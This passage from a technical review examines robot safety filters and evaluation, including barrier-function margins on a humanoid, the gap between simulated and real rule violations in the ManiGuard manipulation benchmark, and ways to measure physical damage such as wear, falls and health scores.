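The right-hand side is negative whenever $x$ is greater than $\delta/\lambda$, so an excess larger than that always shrinks. For a joint that starts exactly at its limit,

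$$x(t) \le \frac{\delta}{\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right).$$

With $\delta=2$ rad/s² and $\lambda=10$ per second, the joint can exceed its velocity limit by up to 0.2 rad/s, or about 11 degrees per second. The excess can reach 0.13 rad/s within a tenth of a second. The corresponding margin for joint position is $4\zeta^2\delta/\lambda^2$, or 0.08 radians (4.6°) for the same values and $\zeta=1$.

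*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) calls this weaker property input-to-state safety. The robot stays inside a set slightly larger than the intended one, by an amount that depends on the disturbance. In simulation, the filter's model almost matches the simulated robot, so $\delta$ is close to zero and the larger set is nearly the same as the intended one. The rollout-based filter in Safety Gym had the same advantage.

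The real H1's mass differed from that of its official model by more than 8 kilograms, over 10% of its weight. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected the model by adding known masses and comparing the model's movements with the robot's, but some error remained.

A larger $\lambda$ would reduce the margin. The highest usual setting is one divided by the length of a control step, or 400 per second on the H1, which would reduce the example's 0.2 rad/s to 0.005 rad/s. In their 2025 study of the arm, Muraccioli and colleagues explain that such a high setting works badly with torque control because it amplifies noise and makes the motors chatter. An error of 0.05 rad/s in the measured speed changes the allowed acceleration by 0.5 rad/s² at $\lambda=10$ and by 20 rad/s² at $\lambda=400$.

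The derivation also assumes that the filter reacts continuously. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, point out that a real filter checks its safety condition only at the start of each control step. They simulated a filter running 1,000 times a second on a model fitted to quadrotor data, and the state still left the safe set. The system had reached a point where the command briefly had no effect on $\dot h$, so the filter approved any command. This loss of influence can't happen with the velocity limit, because acceleration always affects speed, but the filter still doesn't check between steps.

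### Foot impacts and late estimates

A foot strike can change joint speeds faster than the filter can respond. *Impact-Aware Task-Space Quadratic-Programming Control* (Wang, Dehio and colleagues, 2020) describes impacts that last a few milliseconds or less, while controllers typically need 1 to 5 milliseconds per step. If an impact accelerates a joint at 400 rad/s² for one of the H1's 2.5-millisecond steps, a joint already at its speed limit ends the step 1 rad/s too fast, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The formula $\delta/\lambda$ gives a bound of 40 rad/s for this case at $\lambda=10$, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

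After the impact, $\lambda$ determines how long the excess lasts. The filter may take 0.3 seconds to reduce it from 1 to 0.05 rad/s at $\lambda=10$, and 0.03 seconds at $\lambda=100$. If the H1's log counted every control step above the limit, the slower recovery would add about 120 violations and the faster one about 12, but Muraccioli and colleagues don't say whether they counted steps or separate events.

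The filter also depends on an estimate of outside forces and model errors. An observer computes this estimate from the difference between the robot's actual motion and the motion its model predicts, then smooths it to remove noise. Because smoothing delays the estimate, the observer handles a steady error, such as a wrong mass, much better than a sudden one. The same is true of the correction in Real-DRL.

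Suppose a force suddenly adds 40 rad/s² of acceleration to a joint at its speed limit, and the observer's error then decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. At $\lambda=10$, the joint can still exceed the limit by about 0.53 rad/s after 40 milliseconds, even though the observer eventually removes the error completely. Estimation is harder on the H1 because its feet have no force sensors, so the researchers had to estimate the load on each foot from the torque at the knee.

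Muraccioli and colleagues think this delay during foot impacts probably contributed to the velocity violations. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by comparing the times of the violations with the times of the footsteps. They also don't report a measured value of $\delta$ or the size of any violation. The hardware results therefore agree with the theory only in that some violations occurred, and they can't show whether the violations stayed within the predicted margin.

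### When no command meets every limit

An impact can also make the quadratic program infeasible. For the joint that is 1 rad/s too fast, the velocity rule at $\lambda=100$ requires a deceleration of at least 100 rad/s². If the torque limit allows only 60 rad/s², no acceleration satisfies both rules. Lowering $\lambda$ to 10 reduces the required deceleration to 10 rad/s², which avoids the conflict but lets the joint stay too fast for longer.

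Wang and colleagues prevent such conflicts by acting before the impact. At every step near an expected contact, their controller predicts the jump in joint speeds that an immediate impact would cause, and limits the approach speed so that a solution will still exist afterwards. Acc-CBF-QP does not predict this jump. Wang and colleagues tested their controller on a real HRP-4 humanoid.

Instead, Muraccioli and colleagues tried two fallbacks. One applies torques that only resist each joint's motion, which slows the joints but doesn't balance the robot. The other temporarily returns control to the learned policy and clips its torques, leaving the torque limit as the only protection. Neither gives a guarantee while the program is infeasible.

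### Survival, shutdowns and damage

Muraccioli and colleagues used only simulation to test whether the filter makes the humanoid fall sooner, because of the risk to the hardware. They ran 200 trials per controller, with the same set of starting conditions for each. A trial ended when the robot fell, clearly broke a limit or reached 60 seconds. The thresholds for clearly breaking a limit were 1° for joint position, 5% for velocity and a gap of 1 millimetre between body parts.

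The first test used a policy trained with smaller safety distances between the ankles and a command to walk fast on flat ground. Without the filter, the median trial lasted 2.59 seconds, and 84% of trials ended at a joint limit and 16% in a collision. Clipping the torques made no difference. With the filter, the median rose to 2.96 seconds for the acceleration objective and 3.10 seconds for the torque objective, and the robot broke no limits.

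This improvement of up to 20% comes mostly from ending a trial when the robot broke a limit. When the researchers let the unfiltered policy continue past a limit, it stayed up about as long as the filtered ones. So the filter prevented early stops but didn't make the robot better at balancing. Early stops still matter on a robot that shuts itself down at a limit, as the arm did. For the H1, though, the evidence that the filter prevents shutdowns comes entirely from simulation.

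The second test used the policy from the hardware runs on uneven ground unlike its training terrain. The median trial lasted 10 to 11 seconds with or without the filter. Joint violations ended 79% of the unfiltered trials, while falls ended between 42% and 53% of the filtered ones, depending on the version of the filter. Almost none of the other filtered trials can have reached 60 seconds, because only the versions that fell back on the learned policy ever did. Many must therefore have ended with a broken limit, so the filter's perfect record in simulation applies only to flat ground.

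The program became infeasible only on this terrain, at a rate of about 5% with the torque objective and 11% with the acceleration objective. The choice of fallback did not significantly affect survival, and the median differences between versions were below 0.35 seconds.

None of these figures measures damage. Muraccioli and colleagues write that their results show fewer "hardware-damaging failures", but the only hardware failure they describe is the arm's shutdown, a protective measure. They report no broken parts or repairs on either robot. A joint that turns slightly too fast for a few milliseconds counts as a violation, but the excess speed alone would probably do no harm. Wang and colleagues warn that the energy of an impact can travel through the links into the joints and cause severe mechanical damage. This could happen while every joint stays below its speed limit. A fall can also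 do far more harm than a brief excess of speed, and in the fast-walking test the humanoid fell in every trial, although both versions of the filter had zero violations.

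## The same manipulation policies tested in simulation and on a real arm

Muraccioli and colleagues compared simulated and real violations for a single walking policy, so their H1 trials can't show whether a simulator ranks several policies correctly. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on a real robot arm and in simulated versions of the same scenes, and counted successes and violations in each.

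Each of these policies is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs joint movements. No safe policy corrects it. The results therefore show how well a simulator predicts the violations of a learned policy acting alone, and applying them to blended policies requires a further argument.

### Rules that a program can check

ManiGuard is a benchmark of 200 simulated household tasks for a Franka arm, grouped into six families. Every task has a goal and a separate safety rule.

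| Family | Task | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Take an object out of crowded tableware | Nothing topples or drops, and in some tasks no liquid spills |
| Cabinet | Open a drawer, put an object in and close it | Neither the object nor the obstacle topples or drops |
| Stack | Rearrange stacked objects | Nothing topples or drops |
| Lid | Cover a container, then move it | The container stays on the table until the lid is on, and never drops |
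| Jar | Close a jar, then carry it | The jar stays on the table until it is closed, and never topples or drops |
| Dusty | Wipe a container, then pour food into it | The robot never touches or drops the food |

At every time step, a program converts the simulator's state into true-or-false facts. In Clutter and Cabinet, an object counts as toppled once it tilts by more than 45°. The limit is 30° in Stack and Jar, and 15° for containers of liquid. Liquid counts as spilled once more than 15% of it has left its container.

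A small state machine, called a monitor, then applies the rule to these facts. The Jar monitor starts in a waiting state. If the jar closes, that part of the rule no longer restricts the robot. If the jar leaves the table while open, the monitor enters a violated state and stays there. No human or language model judges the simulated trials, so anyone with the recorded states can reproduce the verdict.

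The monitor never stops or corrects the robot, so a trial can succeed and still contain a violation. Among policies trained on ManiGuard's demonstrations, between 6% and 21% of successful simulated trials contained a violation. Two of these policies had almost the same success rate (32.0% and 31.8%), but their violation rates differed by six percentage points.

### Safety by doing nothing

A policy that never moves the arm breaks none of these rules. Peng and colleagues therefore record engagement, which begins when any part of the arm first touches an object relevant to the task. Because they count a violation only if it follows engagement, the violation rate is a product:

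$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{engaged})\times P(\text{violation}\mid\text{engaged}).$$

The table shows simulated results before and after training on ManiGuard's 8,000 demonstrations, all of which complete their task without a violation.

| Policy | Engaged | Violations, all trials | Violations, engaged trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 before | 41.3% | 22.3% | 54.0% |
| π0.5 after | 83.7% | 17.5% | 20.9% |
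| π0 before | 56.3% | 16.7% | 29.6% |
| π0 after | 95.8% | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| SmolVLA before | 33.0% | 16.8% | 51.2% |
| SmolVLA after | 88.7% | 37.3% | 42.1% |

The untrained SmolVLA touched nothing relevant in two-thirds of its trials and broke a rule in half of the trials where it did. Its overall violation rate therefore makes it look slightly safer than the trained π0.5 (16.8% against 17.5%). Training more than doubled SmolVLA's overall violation rate because the policy began to attempt the tasks.

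The violation rate among engaged trials is also hard to compare across policies, because each policy engages in a different mix of tasks. No policy broke a rule in simulated Clutter, and π0.5 engaged far more often there after training, which lowered its overall rate. Without Clutter, its rate still falls from 61% to 29%, so most of the improvement is real.

A blend can lower its violation rate in the same misleading way if its safe policy holds the arm still whenever it is uncertain. The robot will rarely knock anything over, but the violation rate alone won't show how little it did.

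### Twelve matched cells

For the hardware comparison, Peng and colleagues chose one Clutter task and one Cabinet task and built a physical scene to match each. They tested π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6, the three strongest of the trained policies. In the unchanged condition, all 30 trials used the same scene. In the shifted condition, the target object looked different in 15 trials, and the objects stood in different places in the other 15. The two tasks, two conditions and three policies gave twelve combinations, with a total of 360 trials in simulation and 360 on the arm. The Cabinet task ended early both in simulation and on the arm, once the drawer was open and its path was clear.

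The paper reports what share of trials were safe successes, unsafe successes and safe failures. The violation rate is 100% minus the shares of safe successes and safe failures. For π0.5 in the shifted Clutter scenes, that gives $100-60-40=0\%$ in simulation and $100-43.3-0=56.7\%$ on the real arm.

| Scene | Policy | Safe success: simulated | Safe success: real | Violations: simulated | Violations: real |
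|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, unchanged | π0.5 | 80.0% | 86.7% | 0% | 0% |
| | π0 | 76.7% | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |
| | GR00T | 33.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Clutter, shifted | π0.5 | 60.0% | 43.3% | 0% | 56.7% |
| | π0 | 50.0% | 26.7% | 0% | 66.7% |
| | GR00T | 26.7% | 0% | 0% | 53.3% |
| Cabinet, unchanged | π0.5 | 40.0% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| | π0 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| | GR00T | 3.3% | 3.3% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
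| Cabinet, shifted | π0.5 | 23.3% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 63.3% |
| | π0 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| | GR00T | 0% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| Average | | 35.3% | 28.3% | 12.8% | 34.2% |

The policies broke a rule in 46 simulated trials and 123 real ones. Their average success rate, counting both safe and unsafe successes, was almost the same in simulation (36.4%) and on the real arm (37.2%), so comparing success rates alone would have made the simulator seem very accurate.

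Nearly all of the difference in violations comes from the shifted scenes.

| Condition | Simulated violations | Real violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged scenes | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| Shifted scenes | 10.6% | 50.0% |

Changing the scene made violations slightly less common in simulation but almost three times as common on the real arm. This increase can occur without a drop in task success. In the real Clutter scenes, π0.5 completed the task in 87% of unchanged trials and 90% of shifted ones, but the share of trials with violations rose from zero to more than half.

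The difference between simulation and the real arm is most extreme for Clutter. ManiGuard's main evaluation found no violations in 5,775 simulated Clutter trials with seven policies. On the real arm, 57 of 180 Clutter trials had a violation.

### Agreement in order, in trend and in level

A simulator can agree with hardware in several ways. It may rank policies correctly, its scores may rise and fall in proportion to the real ones, or its scores may equal the real ones. A simulator can do perfectly on a statistic that measures one kind of agreement and still lack another kind.

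Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For simulated values $x_i$ and real values $y_i$ with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ ranges from $-1$ to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Suppose three policies have violation rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in simulation, and 40%, 60% and 80% on hardware. The differences from the means are $(-10,0,10)$ and $(-20,0,20)$, so $r = 400/\sqrt{200\cdot800} = 1$. The correlation is perfect, although every hardware rate is at least 30 percentage points higher than the simulated one.

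Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the simulator's ordering mistakes are. ("Violation" here means a wrong ordering and has nothing to do with safety.) Let $S_i$ and $R_i$ be the simulated and real scores of policy $i$. For every pair of policies, $m_{ij}=|R_i-R_j|$ if simulation reverses their real order, and $m_{ij}=0$ otherwise. Then

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j m_{ij}.$$

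MMRV averages the worst ranking mistake for each of the $N$ policies, so reversing two policies with nearly equal real rates raises it only slightly. The best possible value is zero. Suppose three policies have real rates of 20%, 10% and 30%, and simulated rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The simulation reverses the first two policies, which differ by 10 points on hardware. The worst mistakes are therefore 10, 10 and 0 points, and MMRV is 6.7 points.

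These invented results all have the same simulated rates: 10%, 20% and 30%.

| Real rates | $r$ | MMRV | Average real rate minus simulated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60%, 80% | 1.00 | 0 | +40 points |
| 10%, 11%, 60% | 0.87 | 0 | +7 points |
| 20%, 10%, 30% | 0.50 | 6.7 points | 0 |

Across ManiGuard's twelve cells, the correlation $r$ between simulated and real rates is 0.91 for success, 0.88 for safe success and 0.09 for violations. Twelve cells are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the cells were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 0.97 for safe success and from about −0.5 to 0.6 for violations, so simulated and real violation rates could still be moderately correlated.

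Simulation ranked the three policies correctly by safe success in all four scenes, so MMRV was zero each time. But in the shifted Cabinet scenes, it ranked their violation rates in the reverse of the real order. GR00T had the most violations in simulation (30.0%) and the fewest on the real arm (13.3%), while π0.5 had the fewest in simulation (13.3%) and the most on the arm (63.3%). The three policies' largest gaps in real violation rate from a policy they were misranked against were 50, 33.3 and 50 points, which average to an MMRV of 44.4 points.

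Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. Their evidence supports the claim about ranking only if "safer" means a higher rate of safe success, which depends heavily on whether the policy can do the task. In six comparisons between two policies, the rates of rule-breaking differed in simulation. The order was the same on hardware in only two of these comparisons, reversed in three, and tied in one.

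### Why safe success can match when violations do not

Every trial ends as a safe success, a safe failure or a violation. A simulator can predict the share of safe successes well and still get the split between safe failures and violations wrong. In ManiGuard, violations made up 20% of the trials that weren't safe successes in simulation, compared with 48% on the real arm.

Safe success varied widely between cells, from 0% to 87% on the real arm, mainly because some policies were more skilled and some scenes were harder. Those differences carried over from simulation to hardware. The correlation is even higher within each task (0.99 for Clutter and 0.95 for Cabinet), so it isn't just a result of Clutter being easier than Cabinet.

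What happens after a mistake depends more on the physics. When a gripper misses a cup, friction, weight and a centimetre of clearance can determine whether the cup slides, stays put or falls over. Small differences also grow on contact. Peng and colleagues ran one simulated trial twice from the same starting state and random seed. The first camera images differed in 39% of their pixels because the graphics software isn't perfectly repeatable, and contact amplified that difference until the trials differed in length, though both succeeded.

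The six zeros for simulated Clutter also hide any relationship, because identical values can't correlate with anything. But they don't fully explain the lack of correlation, which is only 0.02 for Cabinet alone, where every simulated rate was above zero.

The correlation is 0.79 across the cells with unchanged scenes and −0.80 across those with shifted scenes. Six cells are too few for either correlation to be reliable, but the difference is consistent with the averages. The simulator was more informative about violations in unchanged scenes than in shifted ones.

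### How closely the trials match

The physical scenes only approximately copied the simulated ones. The shifted scenes involved the same kinds of change in both settings, but if the real objects moved further than the simulated ones, the real test was harder. Most of the difference in violations is in the shifted scenes, so such a mismatch could explain a good part of it.

Scoring also differed, with a program judging the simulated trials from exact object positions and the operator judging the real ones by eye. An operator who counted a hard knock as a violation would have been stricter than the 45° rule. But general strictness can't explain the whole difference between the simulated and real results, because in the real Clutter scenes the operator recorded violations in only 4 of 90 unchanged trials, compared with 53 of 90 shifted ones. Tracking the real objects' positions with cameras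 would let the same program score both sets of trials.

The matched results do not include a measure of how much the robot engaged with the task. On the real arm, GR00T's violation rate in Cabinet fell from 70.0% to 13.3% when the scene changed, and 25 of its 30 trials in the changed scene were safe failures. GR00T may have handled the obstacle more carefully, or it may have hardly touched anything.

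The sample is also narrow, with three policies, one scene per task and one type of arm. The same policies appear in every scene, so the twelve cells aren't independent tests of the simulator. Thirty trials leave considerable uncertainty about each rate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 0 violations in 90 simulated trials and 53 in 90 real ones.

### Studies that report high correlations

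Other recent comparisons of simulation and hardware measured task performance. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a real workspace from a short video and tested three kinds of policy in the reconstruction and on a real xArm7. The correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.98 for putting a block into a bowl and 0.99 for putting two pieces of fruit on a plate, and MMRV was zero for both. Each correlation comes from only three points, one per policy, so even 0.98 could easily arise by chance.

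Their simulator also put the success rates in the right order but at the wrong level. Simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case. In ManiGuard, the average simulated success rate was about right, but the violation rate was far too low. An error in success doesn't indicate the size or direction of the error in violations, so a simulator that underestimates success isn't necessarily safer to use.

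X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real evaluation scores. The company matched the appearance and physics of its simulated robots to the real ones and tuned their controllers until the same commands moved both arms to within millimetres of the same position. Its benchmark scores success, progress and completed subtasks. Accurate arm movement helps with all of these, but it doesn't ensure that a simulated cup tips over when a real one would.

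In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) replace the physics engine with a neural network that predicts the next camera image from the robot's actions. They report a strong correlation between simulated and real policy performance.

Simulated and real results do not always correlate strongly, even for task success. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies on nine tabletop tasks, using three simulators and a real arm. The tests changed the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to handle.

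| Simulator | Average $r$ | Lowest $r$ | Highest $r$ | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.67 (appearance) | 0.88 (new objects) | 3.0 points |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.24 (appearance) | 0.99 (instruction) | 6.0 points |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.09 (instruction) | 0.70 (appearance) | 12.8 points |

SIMPLER did not test with new objects. A single average can hide large differences, such as the gap between VLA-Arena's near-perfect result for reworded instructions and its poor result for changes in appearance. The real-arm scores are also imprecise because each combination of policy, task and type of change had only five trials.

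The study also checked whether the changes that hurt a policy most in simulation also hurt it most on hardware. REALM matched the hardware results most closely. Training the policies on a few simulated demonstrations improved the match, raising REALM's average $r$ from 0.79 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the match was worse than with no extra training, possibly because the policies had overfitted to the simulator.

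The same check is useful for safety. In ManiGuard, changing the scene usually reduced safe success both in simulation and on hardware, but the average violation rate rose in one and fell in the other.

None of these correlations measures safety. *DREAM*'s software discards training demonstrations in which the arm bumps into things or moves a joint too fast, but its trials score policies only on success. A policy that knocks over a glass and then completes its task would count as a full success. ManiGuard is a safety benchmark that uses hardware, and Peng and colleagues list three others with at least some real-robot tests.

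### Consequences for a blend

A blend's safe policy matters mainly in a small share of states, such as when a cup has begun to tip. Let $p$ be the probability that a trial reaches a dangerous state, and $q$ the probability that the safe policy then fails to prevent a violation. If violations happen only in this way, the blend's violation rate is $pq$.

If $p=5\%$ and $q$ rises from 10% in simulation to 60% on hardware, the violation rate rises from 0.5% to 3%. The success rate falls by at most 2.5 points, even if every rescued trial would have succeeded, so a comparison of success rates could easily miss the change.

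The simulator can also give the wrong value of $p$. In the shifted Clutter scenes, π0.5 broke no rules in simulation and broke one in 56.7% of real trials. A safe policy that prevented nine out of ten violations would reduce the real rate to about 6% but leave the simulated rate at zero. If it also slowed the robot down, the simulated results would favour removing it. The H1's velocity limit posed the same problem, because the robot's policy never exceeded it in simulation.

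The safe policy may also have little time to act. In the simulated Cabinet tasks, half of the trained SmolVLA's violations came within the first 2% of the time left after first contact, which is at most about six seconds. For the stronger π0, half came within about the first quarter of that time in the unchanged scenes. A policy learning under a blend starts out weak, so its first dangerous mistakes are likely to come soon after it touches something.

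Adding safe demonstrations may not remove the need for a safe policy. For π0.5 on Cabinet, the violation rate among engaged trials was 35% with 8 demonstrations per task, 42% with 32 and 30% with 40. Peng and colleagues suggest that the policy may need examples of near-failures and recoveries. They also propose using the monitor to block unsafe actions. The monitor currently detects that an object has toppled only after the object has passed the limit, so a blend would need to predict toppling in advance.

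A matched test of a blend should therefore measure $p$ and $q$ separately. Running the learned policy alone in simulation and on hardware would show how often it leads to danger in each, provided that engagement is also recorded. A version of SafeExplorer's near-fall test, starting, for example, with the gripper already pressing against a cup, would show how often the safe policy fails in each. Both measurements matter most in the shifted scenes, because the simulated and real violation rates differed most there.

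## From counted violations to physical damage

Matched tests can show how often a robot breaks a rule in simulation and on hardware, but runs with equal violation counts can cause very different amounts of harm. A body of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has kinetic energy $\tfrac12mv^2$. Two contacts at 0.1 metres a second therefore carry a total of $2\times\tfrac12m(0.1)^2=0.01m$. A single contact at 1 metre a second carries $0.5m$, fifty times as much, yet the run with two gentle contacts looks worse by violation count.

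The same arithmetic can make a weak filter look good. Suppose a learned policy makes 95 contacts at 0.1 m/s and five at 1 m/s. A filter that prevents only the gentle contacts reduces the count by 95% but the total energy by 16%, whereas one that prevents only the hard contacts reduces the count by 5% and the energy by 84%.

Whether something breaks also depends on how stiff the contact is. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, a mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ produces a peak force of $v\sqrt{km}$. For a mass of 2 kilograms at 1 m/s, the peak is 100 newtons on a soft surface with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, and 1,000 newtons on a surface a hundred times stiffer. At 0.1 m/s, both forces are a tenth as large. A glass that cracks at 50 newtons would therefore survive contact with the soft surface at 0.1 m/s but break at 1 m/s.

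### Breakage, wear and shutdowns

A part can break suddenly when one load exceeds its strength, or wear down over many loads that individually do no visible harm. A robot can also spill, crush or scratch something nearby without being damaged itself. A protective shutdown often breaks nothing, but it stops the work and can make a legged robot fall.

Wear and falls can require different remedies. *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) studies Leo, a two-legged robot that learns to walk by observing a preprogrammed controller and then improving on it. Without that controller, Leo's gearboxes last only five minutes of learning, because the motor torques are large and change rapidly. Gears have a little play, so their teeth separate and strike again when the torque reverses.

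Koryakovskiy and colleagues compared ways of adding exploration noise. Noise that drifts gradually gave the highest return and the most falls. Making each action depend on the previous one greatly reduced gearbox fatigue, but the robot still fell often. One of their own methods did better than a standard method on return, falls and fatigue, so reducing one kind of damage doesn't have to increase the other.

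Wear can destroy a part without a single violation. If a hypothetical gearbox survives 10,000 torque reversals at full load and the learned policy causes 30 a second, the gearbox lasts about five and a half minutes. If it survives eight times as many reversals at half load, halving the torque extends its life to 44 minutes. In both cases, every command could be within the torque limit.

Falls also vary in severity. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a switching controller for humanoids that takes over only once a fall is inevitable. Compared with unprotected falls, it reduced peak contact force by 68.3% and joint torque by 78.4%, and it prevented 99.3% of collisions with vulnerable parts such as sensors and hands. These improvements would not show up in a count of falls. In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) similarly trained two-legged robots to fall softly and protect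 critical parts, and tested the method in simulation and on hardware.

Different measures of harm can also favour different ways of falling. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an uncontrolled fall was worst on contact force, motor impulse and energy of motion. A policy trained for falling produced the lowest contact force and energy, but holding a default pose produced the lowest motor impulse.

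For a legged robot, cutting the motors may be the most harmful response to danger. *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators* (2023) compared a learned falling policy with the emergency controllers then in use, which freeze or damp the motors. The learned policy reduced the peak impulse on the robot's base, the peak force inside its joints and the acceleration of the base.

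### Collision speed in simulation and force on a real arm

An older experiment shows how hard it is to predict contact force from simulation. In *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) trained a UR5 arm to grasp a cube. The UR5 is a cobot, a collaborative robot that works close to people. They penalised their safety-driven policy for collisions, moving joints too fast and colliding at more than 250 millimetres a second, a limit from an industrial standard. They penalised the conventional policy only for failed grasps and its distance from the cube.

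The researchers trained both policies in simulation and ran them on the real arm without further training, with 20 tests per scenario. They measured collision speed in simulation and collision force on the real arm, expecting slower collisions to produce less force.

| Measure | No obstacle: conventional | No obstacle: safety-driven | Obstacle: conventional | Obstacle: safety-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
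| Collision speed, simulated | 0.439 m/s | 0.231 m/s | 0.264 m/s | 0.209 m/s |
| Collision force, real | 34.9 N | 37.1 N | 24.1 N | 32.0 N |
| Joint-speed violations per test, simulated | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.163 | 0.158 |
| Joint-speed violations per test, real | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.26 | 2.05 |

Safety training reduced the simulated collision speed by 47% without the obstacle and by 21% with it, but on the real arm, the safety-driven policy's collision force was 6% and 33% higher, respectively, than the conventional policy's. The two policies violated joint-speed limits about equally often in simulation, but the safety-driven policy did so five to eight times as often on the arm. The simulation results matched the arm better for collisions with the obstacle, which were less frequent with the safety-driven policy both in simulation (14.2 per test against 17.5) and on the arm (0.05 against 0.32).

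Abbas and colleagues suspect the simulator's physics engine, particularly its calculation of contact points. The spring formula suggests that something else also differed. Without the obstacle, the simulated speeds would produce the real forces only if $km$ were four times as large for the safety-driven policy, although the arm and bench were the same. More likely, the real arm hit things faster than the simulated one, or kept pushing after contact. The extra joint-speed violations are consistent with faster impacts, but the researchers recorded neither collision speed on the real arm nor force in simulation, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

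The simulated and real trials also weren't matched. The simulated averages cover policies from throughout training, including early, clumsy ones, while the real arm ran only the finished ones. The force averages come from few collisions, so a 6% difference means little.

They then counted each collision or speed violation as a failure and used the number of steps between failures to help grade the controllers under IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related control systems. On the arm, the safety-driven policy averaged 742 steps between failures and the conventional one averaged 440, but both received level 2 on a four-level scale. The calculation assumed that the failures were not hazardous, so the step counts don't measure severity.

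### A health score for robots and objects

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, try to measure harm directly in simulation. Their software adds a health score to existing simulators of household tasks. Every object starts at 100 points, and so does the robot. At each time step, the software subtracts damage from contact, heat and liquid:

$$h(t)=h(t-1)-d_{\text{contact}}(t)-d_{\text{heat}}(t)-d_{\text{liquid}}(t).$$

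It scores each rigid part separately and gives the whole object the score of its worst part. An object with a score of zero counts as completely damaged.

For contact, the software splits the force on a part into $F_\parallel$, which lies along the part's acceleration, and $F_\perp$, which lies across it. A sudden blow contributes mostly to $F_\parallel$, while squeezing or pushing against something fixed contributes mostly to $F_\perp$. The damage is

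$$d_{\text{contact}}=\Lambda\,\max(\alpha F_\parallel+\beta F_\perp-F_0,\;0),$$

where $F_0$ is the load that the part tolerates, $\Lambda$ is the number of points lost per newton above it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the sensitivity to each kind of force. Heat damage grows with the number of degrees outside a permitted range. Liquid damage grows with the number of simulated droplets that touch the part beyond a permitted number. Only one of the two simulators, OmniGibson, models heat and liquid for this purpose, so in RoboCasa the score covers contact alone.

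The table lists some of the published settings, with forces in newtons. The last column shows the excess load that would use up all 100 points in one step.

| Object | α | β | Tolerated load | Points lost per newton | Excess that destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 | 1 |
| Bottle of beer | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 | 1 |
| Bottle of wine | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
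| Coffee cup | 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 | 100 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1 | 70 | 0.2 | 500 |

Balaji and colleagues set these values by hand. They advise users to start from the values for a similar object and adjust them slightly. They describe the score as a proxy for unsafe interactions, not an exact model of materials. They didn't break real objects to calibrate the thresholds, and some values look arbitrary. For instance, they rate a beer bottle as fragile as a wineglass and able to tolerate less than a third of the load of a wine bottle.

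The software models damage to the robot but gives almost no weight to blows. With $\alpha=0.01$, a 1,000-newton force along a part's acceleration counts as 10 newtons, far below the 70-newton threshold. A steady sideways push of 80 newtons removes 2 points of health per step and would use up the robot's health in 50 steps. Contacts below the threshold never reduce health, however often they happen, and the formula has no term for motor torque or gear reversals. The wear that limited Leo to five minutes would therefore leave the robot's health at 100.

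The published formula also has no term for the length of a time step. A one-second push removes twice as many points at 60 steps a second as at 30. Impacts can be even more sensitive to step length. Suppose a 0.1-kilogram wineglass lands at 1 m/s and the simulator stops it within one step. If the step is 10 milliseconds, the average force is 10 newtons and the glass is unharmed. At 5 milliseconds, the force is 20 newtons and the glass loses all its health. Thresholds tuned at one step length may therefore be wrong at another.

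### Policies trained with the health score

Several experiments tested whether the score helps robots learn safer behaviour. In one group, people remotely controlled a simulated robot to demonstrate five tasks, with or without live health bars on screen. A task counted as safely completed if every object finished with more than 95 points. A policy trained on all the counter-wiping demonstrations completed the task in every trial, but safely in only 35% of them. Across the tasks, training only on demonstrations with health bars, or removing harmful data afterwards, raised the rate of safe completion.

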